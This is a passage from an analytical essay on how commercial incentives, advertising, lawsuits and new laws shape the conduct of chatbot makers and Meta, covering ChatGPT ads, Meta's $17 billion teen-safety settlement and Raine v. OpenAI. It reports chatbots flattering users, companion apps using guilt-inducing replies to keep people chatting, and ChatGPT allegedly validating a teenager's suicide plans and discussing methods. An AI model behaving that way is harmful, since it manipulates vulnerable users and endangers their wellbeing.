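OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers within days after protests. There was a decent case for restoring it, since some people had built their work around GPT-4o and losing a companion overnight could itself cause distress. But the decision also exposed a weakness in the subscription argument, because the people most attached to a flattering model may be the most willing to pay for it, whether or not it is good for them in the long term. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

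In October 2025, two months after OpenAI wrote that its goal wasn't to hold people's attention, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to the internal messages. His announcement linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by year's end.

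The target didn't contradict the wording of the August post, where OpenAI still treated return visits as a measure of usefulness. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, made the same point to the *Times*. OpenAI also kept GPT-5 as the default instead of going back to the model people had found warmer, and let users choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly".

Even so, OpenAI followed a pattern that recurs in Meta's history. It needed billions of dollars from investors, its growth was under threat, and managers responded by setting a numerical target with a deadline. A team that found a way to make ChatGPT less habit-forming that autumn would have been working against a company goal.

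### The retreat from erotica

Altman announced the plan to allow erotica for adults, which would have reversed the Replika-era ban, in the same month as the Code Orange. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic chat feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Its well-being advisers had opposed it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes resistance from employees and investors as well. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of children, and this alarmed OpenAI's investors, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). OpenAI also worried that its unreliable age checks would let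 minors use the feature.

Investors don't always push a company towards more use. They also fear lawsuits and scandals, and a feature that could expose children to sexual conversations risked both. This pressure protects people best against harms that would look terrible in a headline. Investors are much less likely to worry about an adult who gradually stops calling friends because a chatbot is easier company.

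OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). That is better than launching first, but it leaves open what result would persuade the company to drop explicit chats for good.

### Advertising arrives in ChatGPT

In May 2024 Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a "last resort", but OpenAI was selling ads less than two years later.

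OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see people's conversations. OpenAI would always offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan. The company also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and said that it put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. Its August 2025 post had contained no such ranking, so the arrival of advertising made the written commitment stronger.

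OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said the company would choose ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads. Someone asking about recipes might see an ad for a meal kit below the answer. People on the free plan could refuse ads, but would get fewer messages each day.

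OpenAI promised that during the test it would keep ads away from people it believed to be under 18 and from conversations about health, mental health or politics. The post ended with a list of what would "always remain true": answers would stay independent, conversations private and people in control. Time spent was not on that list. OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the January sentence and still refers readers to its principles, but it has guaranteed some of them more firmly than others.

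The business then grew quickly:

- By 31 August, ChatGPT's ads were available in more than 40 countries and were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).
- On 5 October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced ads with product pictures, which can appear while ChatGPT is generating an image.
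- By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gave 83, and said the number of advertisers had been 20,000 in late August.

Ads can make longer conversations add to a company's profit instead of reducing it. The table assumes that each reply costs one cent, as in the earlier example, and brings in an average of two cents from ads. Both figures are invented.

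| Plan | Company's gain from 200 messages a month | Company's gain from 1,000 messages a month |
|---|---|---|
| $8 subscription without ads | $6 | −$2 |
| Free with ads | $2 | $10 |
| $8 subscription with ads | $10 | $18 |

The last row combines a fixed fee with ads, as ChatGPT Go does. The fixed fee gives the company a reason to discourage heavy use, but once the average reply brings in more from ads than it costs to generate, extra messages add to profit.

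OpenAI is probably a long way from that point. Its ads bring in money at an annual rate of $1 billion, or about $1 for each of its billion weekly users, whereas Facebook took in about $20 per user in 2017. In 2025, OpenAI spent more than ten times as much per user on computing as these ads bring in. The comparison is rough, because the computing bill includes research and many users see no ads. But for now, a typical free user who chats for an extra hour almost certainly costs OpenAI money.

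OpenAI's incentives also depend on how it charges for ads. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or bid for results such as purchases, which rewards OpenAI more for showing a relevant ad when someone is likely to act on it than for prolonging a conversation. A person who asks which washing machine to buy and leaves after two minutes may bring in more revenue than one who talks for hours about a divorce. But more conversations create more chances to show such ads, so OpenAI has another reason to want people to keep coming back.

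OpenAI reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them, but it didn't define the metrics. People may also leave ads undismissed because they have learned to ignore them.

### Hitzig's comparison with Facebook

Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who had spent two years helping to shape how the company built and priced its models, resigned on the day the test began. Her essay in *The New York Times* was titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

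Hitzig didn't think advertising was wrong in itself and accepted that AI is expensive to run, but she worried about how much people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* quotes her description of these conversations as an unprecedented "archive of human candor". Advertising based on them could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent.

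She compared OpenAI with Facebook, which had promised that users would control their data. She argued that Facebook abandoned this principle as it grew, the technology site Futurism reported. She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its rules but feared that later versions would not.

In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026), a longtime commentator on the internet business, thought OpenAI's small sponsored links looked harmless. He saw the same cautious start that Google had made 25 years earlier and Facebook in 2012. But he noticed that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats, goals and ways for businesses to "interact with consumers".

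Eight months later, part of their prediction had come true. OpenAI had added pictures, audience targeting and purchase tracking to its ads, and it planned ads that worked in "more native ways" within ChatGPT. None of that breaks the January principles, and no evidence has emerged that advertisers influence the answers. But the closer ads come to the conversation, the harder it will be for users to tell them from the answers. Outsiders will also find it difficult to check that the answers are independent, because any bias towards advertisers could be slight and spread over millions of replies.

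### Anthropic's promise to stay free of ads

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, promising in *Claude is a space to think* that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers would not influence Claude's replies.

Anthropic gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore stress, surroundings and habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. The company also objected to ads that are separate from the answer, because they reward a developer for increasing the time people spend and "how often they return". OpenAI had defended the second measure as a sign of usefulness, but Anthropic argued that the most helpful conversation might be short and lead to no others.

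It also argued from history, much as Hitzig did, that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. What has happened with ChatGPT's ads since then fits that description fairly well.

Anthropic can keep its promise to refuse ads more easily than OpenAI could. It earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions, so it gives up less by refusing ads, and it gains a selling point against OpenAI. But Anthropic still has a reason to encourage reliance, because its subscribers can cancel. The company also allowed for a change of policy, saying that if it needed to revisit its approach, it would be "transparent about our reasons".

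### A safety promise that gave way

Anthropic did revisit another promise that same month. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause. It reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

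This promise concerned dangerous capabilities, not users' well-being, but the pressure on it was the kind Harris had described. Anthropic has a serious argument that a pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals released equally capable models a few months later. But it also had rivals in 2023 and could have made the same argument then, whereas by 2026 it had far more business to lose by pausing.

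Anthropic at least announced and explained the change, but the episode still suggests caution about any promise meant to hold when competitors don't follow suit. A promise not to foster reliance on Claude is less vulnerable to competition, because keeping it can benefit Anthropic's users whatever other companies do. Anthropic could still lose customers to a chatbot that flatters them more.

### What share offerings would add

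In June 2026, OpenAI followed Anthropic in filing to sell shares to the public, and it was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026).

That price assumes a lot of growth. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion and that it had given prospective investors a target of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue by the end of the year. It was also heading for total revenue of more than $40 billion a year. At August's rate, advertising would supply about 2.5% of that, so OpenAI doesn't yet depend on it. But missing a target given to investors is harder to hide than missing an internal one, and product managers will know the target.

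A share offering can also help outsiders, because companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their finances and main risks, and investors can sue if those descriptions are misleading. OpenAI might have to explain how much of its growth comes from free users, or what would happen to its income if regulators restricted companion-like features.

Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that he doesn't care about "the next quarter or so", and his majority of Meta's shareholder votes gives him more freedom to ignore investors than most chief executives have. Yet teams at Meta rejected features that lowered their metrics. A publicly traded chatbot maker that reports daily users every quarter, as Facebook did in 2018, would give its teams the same reason to reject such features.

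## How courts made Meta's promises enforceable

A manager who turns down a well-being feature to protect a growth target breaks no law if the company promised it only in a blog post. In 2026, American courts made several of Meta's promises about teenagers legally enforceable. The company lost in two states, then agreed to a consent judgment, which is a settlement that a court enters as its own order. If Meta breaks the terms, the states can ask a judge to enforce them.

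### From the first verdict to the settlement

The Los Angeles jury that heard Zuckerberg testify found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to the young woman who had sued them. The verdict is under appeal. Meta's profit in 2025 was about $60 billion, or nearly $7 million an hour, so the award itself did not threaten the company. But this was a test case for similar suits that many other families and school districts had filed.

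New Mexico won far more. It sued Meta in December 2023 for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, which means harm to something the public shares, such as health or safety. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. On 6 August, a judge ruled on the nuisance claim and added $567 million, a 90-hour monthly limit on young people's use, and safeguards for Meta's chatbots. The $942 million total includes five years of mitigation, according to *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, a briefing from the New Mexico Legislature.

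Ninety hours a month averages about three hours a day, but a monthly allowance does little to protect sleep because a teenager could use it all in nine ten-hour days.

Twelve days after that ruling, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland. They and other states had sued in October 2023, alleging that Meta misled the public about the dangers of Facebook and Instagram and collected data from children under 13 in breach of federal privacy law. Meta replied that its actions had been "reasonable and lawful at all times", according to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026), which both sides filed.

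The two sides negotiated for more than two years but reached a deal only in the second week of the trial. Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that the deal spared Zuckerberg from testifying. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, which had campaigned for many of the changes, told Jackson that Meta had made a business decision to avoid the risk of more damaging evidence. She would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear that evidence.

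Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal on 26 August, the day the parties filed it. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that she pressed the lawyers on its details before approving it. She had to decide whether the agreement was fair, reasonable and consistent with the law and public policy, but not whether its terms would make teenagers better off or whether she could have imposed them herself after a trial.

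### Why the legal shield didn't stop these cases

Since 1996, a US law called Section 230 has protected websites from most claims over what their users post, because it bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of someone else's words. If a girl develops an eating disorder after watching videos that praise starvation, her family will usually lose a case that blames Instagram for hosting the videos.

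The states and families based their cases on Meta's own conduct. New Mexico's claims concerned the company's design choices and deceptive statements, not users' content. Section 230 doesn't cover Meta's own statements, such as telling parents that its app protects teenagers. The girl's family could also argue that Instagram was badly designed because it let her sign up at ten by entering a false birthday.

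Courts had allowed some lawsuits over product design before. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over a filter that displayed a user's speed. Their sons had died in a high-speed car crash, and the parents said the filter encouraged reckless driving. Their claim didn't depend on what anyone had posted.

Design is harder to separate from content in a feed. Endless scrolling holds people's attention only if some of the videos interest them, so a company can argue that a claim about scrolling is really about the videos. Gonzalez Rogers partly accepted this reasoning in a 2023 ruling on the families' cases. She let the families sue over weak parental controls, poor age checks and the lack of tools for users to limit their own time. But she held that Section 230 barred claims over missing default time limits and night-time blocks, because such limits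 would make a platform publish less of what its users post.

The settlement she approved three years later contains both a default time limit and a night-time block. Meta could agree to terms that the states might not have won in her court. The New Mexico judge did order a time limit, so the two judges seem to differ on what a state can win in court.

### What Meta has to do now

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the settlement's main terms. Many of them require Meta to provide stronger versions of features it already offered.

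| | Instagram's earlier version | Consent judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | A reminder after 60 minutes, which teenagers could snooze for the day | A two-hour limit that only a parent can lift |
| Night | Muted notifications from 10pm to 7am | The same, plus no access from midnight to 6am unless a parent allows it |
| School hours | No equivalent in Teen Accounts at launch | Muted notifications from 8am to 3pm |
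| Like counts | Hidden if a teenager chose to hide them | Hidden by default |
| Cosmetic surgery filters | Allowed but not recommended | Banned for under-18s |

The two-hour limit covers Facebook and Instagram combined, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). With separate limits, a teenager could have spent two hours on one app and then two more on the other.

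The limit is much stricter than TikTok's passcode prompt. Unlike ChatGPT's parental controls, it stays on even if a parent never opens the settings, which should matter a lot because few families change defaults.

California describes the requirement to hide likes as a ban. But PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), which describes the signed order, says Meta must hide likes by default. That is weaker than a ban if teenagers can change the setting themselves.

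Meta must also respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours. Anyone with access to the records can check whether it does, but Meta could meet the target by quickly rejecting reports that deserved more attention. Its duty to "maintain, review, and improve" its existing protections against harmful content is much vaguer. Teenagers most needed a precise standard for these protections, because all eight of the Instagram features for sensitive content that Béjar and his colleagues tested in 2025 had failed.

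The terms California lists do not change how Meta measures success. Its product teams can still aim for more daily users and higher retention, as long as they obey the rules for under-18s.

### Error rates and the auditor

All of these protections depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. Companies usually promise to use age checks without saying how well they must work, but the judgment sets maximum error rates for Meta's checks.

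A ceiling on the share of teenagers a platform may misclassify as adults gives the company a reason to find its own mistakes. Suppose a platform has 10 million teenage users and the ceiling is 5% (both figures are invented), so it can misclassify up to 500,000 of them and still comply. If it misclassified 12%, as OpenAI's system reportedly did, it would be 700,000 over the limit and would have to improve. To measure the rate honestly, someone would have to test the system on people whose ages are known from another source, because a company can't count the teenagers it has failed to identify.

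An independent auditor will oversee Meta's compliance for five years. California says the auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources", report regularly and be able to take concerns to the attorneys general. Outsiders had previously relied on leaks, lawsuits and fake accounts. Four years after Meta announced Instagram's rule on messages from adult strangers, Béjar found the hole in it. An auditor running the same test every few months could have found the hole much sooner.

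However, reporting results to the attorneys general does not make them public. The settlement also ended a trial that had been revealing internal documents, so the public could learn less about Meta than it would have from a few more weeks in court.

The auditor's access may also depend on what counts as confidential legal advice. At the approval hearing, Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, Law360 reports. In 2023, Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were blacking out critical safety information in material for Mosseri. If Meta can withhold a document from the auditor by sending it through a lawyer, the auditor's access will be narrower than it sounds.

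### Where the judgment is weak

The daily limit doesn't count messaging or long videos. There are decent reasons for both exemptions, since few people would want an app to cut off a teenager who was asking a friend for help, and a documentary differs from an endless feed of clips. But a boy with a two-hour limit could still spend three hours and 40 minutes on the app by watching two hours of short videos, messaging friends for an hour and watching a 40-minute video.

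Meta also keeps discretion over pauses in teenagers' use, which is worrying because its managers kept "Take a Break" optional to protect their metrics.

Teenagers may find other ways round the rules. Gonzalez Rogers largely supported the agreement but worried about "potential backdoors" in the parental controls, according to the Daily Journal. A teenager might open a second account with an adult's birthday, or create a fake parent account. The limits on age-check errors should help with the first problem, because Meta would have to catch most teenagers who use an adult's birthday to comply.

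The judgment's ban on false, misleading or deceptive statements about safety features may be its most important term, because it could cover claims that are accurate but misleading. Mosseri's claim that 90% of teenagers with break reminders kept them on may have been correct, but a parent could easily have taken it to mean that most teenagers used the feature.

It would help if an auditor compared statements like that with Meta's internal data before parents relied on them. But the audit doesn't cover the ban on misleading claims, and a majority of a committee of states must vote to enforce it. This rule protects Meta from a single attorney general seeking publicity, but it also means that a state with good evidence of a misleading claim must first persuade others to act. If they hesitate, the ban may give parents little more than the consumer protection laws the states originally sued under.

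### The clause about TikTok and YouTube

Under the agreement, Meta's limits become stricter and it pays the states more if other platforms accept similar terms.

| | Meta alone | If rivals adopt similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours | One hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| Meta's payments | About $12 billion | About $17 billion |

The privacy group EPIC says roughly the last 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making matching payments.

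Meta argues that it "cannot do it alone" because teenagers move between dozens of apps a day. Suppose a girl spends three hours a day on Instagram and one on TikTok. If she moves her third hour to TikTok because of Meta's two-hour limit, she still spends four hours on her phone, and TikTok gets the advertising revenue from that hour. If Meta, TikTok and YouTube each had a one-hour limit, she could spend at most three hours on them combined.

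The clause is a serious attempt to deal with this problem, which Harris described in 2013. A company that fears losing users to its rivals can agree in advance to do more once those rivals do the same. But the rivals have a reason to refuse, because they gain users when a competitor adopts limits and would lose some by adopting their own. The agreement therefore gives the states a large financial reason to press the rivals to join. California would get $1.5 billion if the rivals held out and up to $2.1 billion if they joined.

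Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, describes this as a corporation paying state officials "a bounty" to impose rules on its competitors, and says she could find no precedent for it. Her objection is strong because attorneys general are supposed to decide whether to pursue TikTok or YouTube on the evidence against those companies, and $5 billion from a competitor gives them another motive. Meta also helped write the terms, which probably suit its own products better than its rivals'.

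The clause also weakens the protection for teenagers who use Meta's apps today. If a one-hour daily limit is better than a two-hour limit, many of them would benefit from it even if TikTok did nothing, because they wouldn't all spend every lost minute on another app. They have to wait for the stricter limit because of decisions by companies they can't influence.

Meta accepted a two-hour limit and a night-time block without any guarantee that its competitors would follow, so a company can act alone despite fear of losing users. But Meta did so only after losing twice in court and when it was more than a week into another trial, and it agreed to the stricter version only if others joined.

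### How much the settlement costs

Reports put the size of the settlement anywhere from $16.8 billion to $18 billion, mostly because they count different things:

- **$16.8 billion** was an early figure. Clausen and Fernandez (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, reported it on the morning of the deal.
- **$17.1 billion** is the maximum JURIST gives for the agreement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. PPC Land puts the maximum at $17.2 billion, based on the documents attached to the judgment, and California rounds it to $17 billion.
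- **$18 billion** adds a separate settlement of more than $1 billion with Texas.

New Mexico's $942 million is a separate court award. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are the only states missing from California's list of participants.

About $12 billion of the main agreement is guaranteed. Jackson cites an estimate that the settlement will cost Meta about three months' profit. That is close to the maximum of $17.1 billion, which is about 29% of Meta's 2025 profit of $60 billion. But Meta will pay over ten years. In equal instalments, the maximum would be about $1.7 billion a year, or 2.9% of its 2025 profit, and the guaranteed part would be 2%. Inflation would also reduce the real cost of the later payments.

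The amount looks larger compared with Meta's advertising revenue from teenagers, which Zuckerberg puts at about $2 billion a year at most. The maximum payments would use up most of that revenue for a decade. But they would do little to encourage Meta to behave well in future, because it owes the guaranteed $12 billion however well its new protections work. To influence Meta's future behaviour, the states have to rely on the auditor and the judge.

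### The case for and against the deal

Grosshans thought the settlement was imperfect but said it included many of the protections her organisation had been fighting for. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said the settlement proved that "the prospect of paying real money works" (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer for families suing social media companies, told Jackson that product changes and transparency would matter more in the long run than money.

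Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It presents the agreement as a new industry standard that builds on Teen Accounts and its long-standing work with parents. This description omits the trial but is partly fair. Teen Accounts had introduced private profiles and parental permission two years earlier, and some of those protections worked when outsiders tested them.

Others thought the terms didn't go far enough. Under-18s will be able to choose a feed that doesn't select posts based on what has held their attention before. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University called this "a major missed opportunity", because teenagers have to switch it on and few people change their settings. The option also covers only the home feed and shows posts in chronological order, which users tend to dislike. She would have preferred to let people choose the topics and accounts they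 see.

Rosenblat's criticism is hard to rebut because Meta's experience with optional features supports it. The plaintiffs blamed the feed's design for compulsive use, and the settlement leaves that design in place for any teenager who doesn't look for the alternative.

Civil liberties groups worry more about what the agreement requires. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the limits on notifications were reasonable on their own. But she told Jackson that the age checks would force Meta to collect much more data about all its users, including adults. She also feared that requiring Meta to keep sexual content from minors could lead to censorship of material about LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health.

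The states' agreement with Meta includes a release covering age assurance, which gives the company some legal protection. Other companies that build similar systems can't assume the release protects them, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture*. Meta must collect more data about people's ages, and the release reduces its legal risk for doing so. Meta could hardly have accepted strict error ceilings if the same states could then sue it for trying to meet them, but users may have less protection if it handles the data badly.

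Critics also object on constitutional grounds that the attorneys general used a settlement to get changes that judges would have struck down in a law. Courts have given mixed rulings on state laws that require similar design changes, partly because the First Amendment limits how governments can regulate speech. Ruane said it was unclear whether anyone could challenge the settlement, even users whom it censors. Marquez-Garrett answered, "Private parties can do what they want."

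That description fits Meta better than it fits 47 state governments. A company is free to limit teenagers to two hours a day, but it is reasonable to worry when governments get through negotiation what they may not be allowed to legislate. But the states had brought claims under existing consumer protection and privacy laws, and Meta, which had some of the best lawyers in the country, could have let the jury decide. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, points out that neither side in a settlement gets everything it wants and that campaign groups are rarely satisfied.

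### What has happened since September

Bell (2026), in *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*, reported the day after the deal that it could force Meta's biggest competitors to reshape their apps. TikTok settled with Alabama about a month later. Keller found that the product changes in TikTok's settlement resembled Meta's and were sometimes worded identically, though the terms also differ in ways she thinks matter.

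TikTok's agreement with Alabama depends even more on other states joining. Alabama gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million, or 61% of the total, if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Meta's deal gives states a reason to press for tough terms on TikTok, because they get the extra money only if TikTok's restrictions match Meta's. Alabama, by contrast, has a reason to encourage other states to settle with TikTok, even if they might have won more at trial.

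TikTok filed its settlement late on a Friday afternoon, and it has received far less attention than Meta's. Keller notes that the official document couldn't be searched. A settlement with one state is unlikely to trigger the stricter version of Meta's limits, which also depends on YouTube.

Meta's judgment took effect on 27 August and gave the company six months, until late February 2027, to make the product changes. The first useful evidence will be how many parents lift the two-hour limit and how much time teenagers spend on the apps once it is in force.

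## What holds chatbot makers to their commitments

A company can break a promise about its chatbot with little consequence unless outsiders can detect the breach and penalize it, as courts have begun to do with Meta over Instagram. The rules that apply to chatbots mostly concern sexual conversations with children, suicide, and telling people that they are talking to a machine. Few address flattery or dependence, the subjects of OpenAI's and Anthropic's broadest promises.

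### New Mexico's order on Meta's chatbots

The judgment against Meta published by New Mexico Courts (2026) requires the company to "prohibit and prevent" under-18s in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. Until August 2025, Meta's written internal standards had allowed its chatbots to flirt with children, which the judgment forbids.

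Meta had argued in court that teenagers often get around its age checks and safety tools. Yet Judge Bryan Biedscheid wrote that, when the case turned to chatbots, the company expressed "exasperated surprise" that people weren't using them as intended. He found that Meta should have expected mischievous and malicious use. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow him, but his reasoning could be used against OpenAI, which has blamed misuse in a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

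Read literally, "prohibit and prevent" puts Meta in breach if even one teenager gets a chatbot to flirt. A judge would probably be more lenient, since nobody can make a language model refuse every time, but Meta would have to explain any failures the state brought to court.

The arrangements for checking compliance are weaker. Meta must file a progress report in the public court record twice a year, but it writes the report itself. In *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, Swift (2026) writes that New Mexico could not get an auditor like the one in the later multi-state settlement. Researchers can do some of the checking themselves by posing as teenagers, as Béjar did on Instagram.

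The order is also limited. In *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, Huamani and Schuettler (2026) point out that it protects only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes, and that Meta has said it will appeal. Meta's obligations last five years, a period that pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond.

It isn't clear which apps the order covers. The passage on chatbots names none, but elsewhere Biedscheid wrote that his orders don't apply to WhatsApp because it doesn't recommend strangers or content to teenagers. That reason is unrelated to the AI characters Meta also offers on WhatsApp.

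The two-hour limit in the $17 billion consent judgment has a similar problem. It covers Facebook and Instagram, so time in the separate Meta AI app doesn't count, and it exempts messaging within Instagram. If a chat with an AI character counts as messaging, a girl who has used up her two hours on videos could keep talking to the character all evening. Exempting messages between friends makes much more sense than exempting a chatbot that Meta has tuned for engagement.

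### What the new chatbot laws require

New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots, and the European Union's AI Act covers some of the same ground.

| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Tell users at the start, and every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human; have a procedure for signs of suicidal thoughts | The state attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
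| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Publish a procedure for suicidal thoughts; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Anyone whom a violation injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| The EU's AI Act, in force in stages since 2025 | Don't manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm; tell people they are talking to a machine | National regulators | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned manipulation |

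California law requires companion chatbots to remind users to take breaks, something ChatGPT already did voluntarily. But the three-hour interval is long enough that a teenager could talk to a chatbot for two and a half hours without seeing a reminder. TikTok's prompt appeared after only an hour and still barely reduced viewing.

The duty to remind minors applies only when the company knows that a user is a minor, so a company that invests in good age prediction has to remind more users than one that accepts whatever birthday people type in. The right to sue is also limited. A company that failed to show the reminder to 20,000 teenagers could in theory owe $20 million, but each teenager would have to show that the missing reminder had injured them.

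From July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the office will publish the data. The numbers will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the company had become better at detecting it. Companies don't have to report how many people depend on the chatbot or how it affects them over time.

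An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that clause, along with a requirement for outside audits. The clause on rewards and use was the part of the bill closest to OpenAI's promise not to try to hold people's attention, and a company that meant its promise would have lost little by accepting it. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said it could amount to a total ban for minors.

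Washington state has since revived the idea with House Bill 2225, which takes effect in January 2027. It targets "manipulative engagement techniques" used on minors, such as discouraging breaks or making them feel guilty for leaving. De Freitas and colleagues found replies like these in five of the six companion apps they tested, and an enforcer could use much the same test.

General assistants may fall under some of these laws too. California defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The state exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT could well qualify because it remembers past chats and many people confide in it. OpenAI might argue that it is mainly a tool for work and study.

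The European law carries the largest penalties, but a regulator would have to show that manipulation distorted someone's decisions and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The "one more thing" reply kept people chatting for an extra minute or so, which would hardly count as significant harm by itself. European privacy law has been easier to use. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million, partly for having no effective age checks. The fine concerned personal data, not whether users had become too attached to their companions.

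Congress has moved more slowly. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that a Senate committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act yet again in the week of the New Mexico ruling.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children before and after release. The companies must answer, though they could ignore the same questions from a researcher.

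The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots is a study, so it doesn't itself require any company to change a product. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff's report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would come out in mid-2029, when most of the products it describes would be gone. The companies' answers would be more useful if they led the commission to bring a case before then.

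The FTC has punished broken promises before. In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about their privacy. It paid no fine but accepted an order against misleading them again. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, about 9% of its revenue the year before. The second violation was expensive because the order was already in place, and the FTC has no such order about how ChatGPT treats its users' well-being.

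### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, validated his plans and offered to draft his suicide note.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the family argues ChatGPT was a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The family also claims negligence. Showing that the company could have built a safer product helps support such claims. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the suit, OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

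The comparison with song lyrics is powerful but not quite fair, because cutting off a suicidal teenager mid-conversation might do harm, while refusing to print lyrics harms nobody. It is a stronger criticism of the specific replies in the complaint, because a chatbot can refuse to discuss methods and still keep talking to someone in distress.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and said he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission. It also said he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times. These claims and the family's could all be true. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which someone in a long crisis is likely to have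 often.

More of the evidence may become public. OpenAI filed the chat transcripts under seal but later reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of them secret (OpenAI, 2025). The full record would help a jury judge whether the family's lawyers quoted the conversations fairly.

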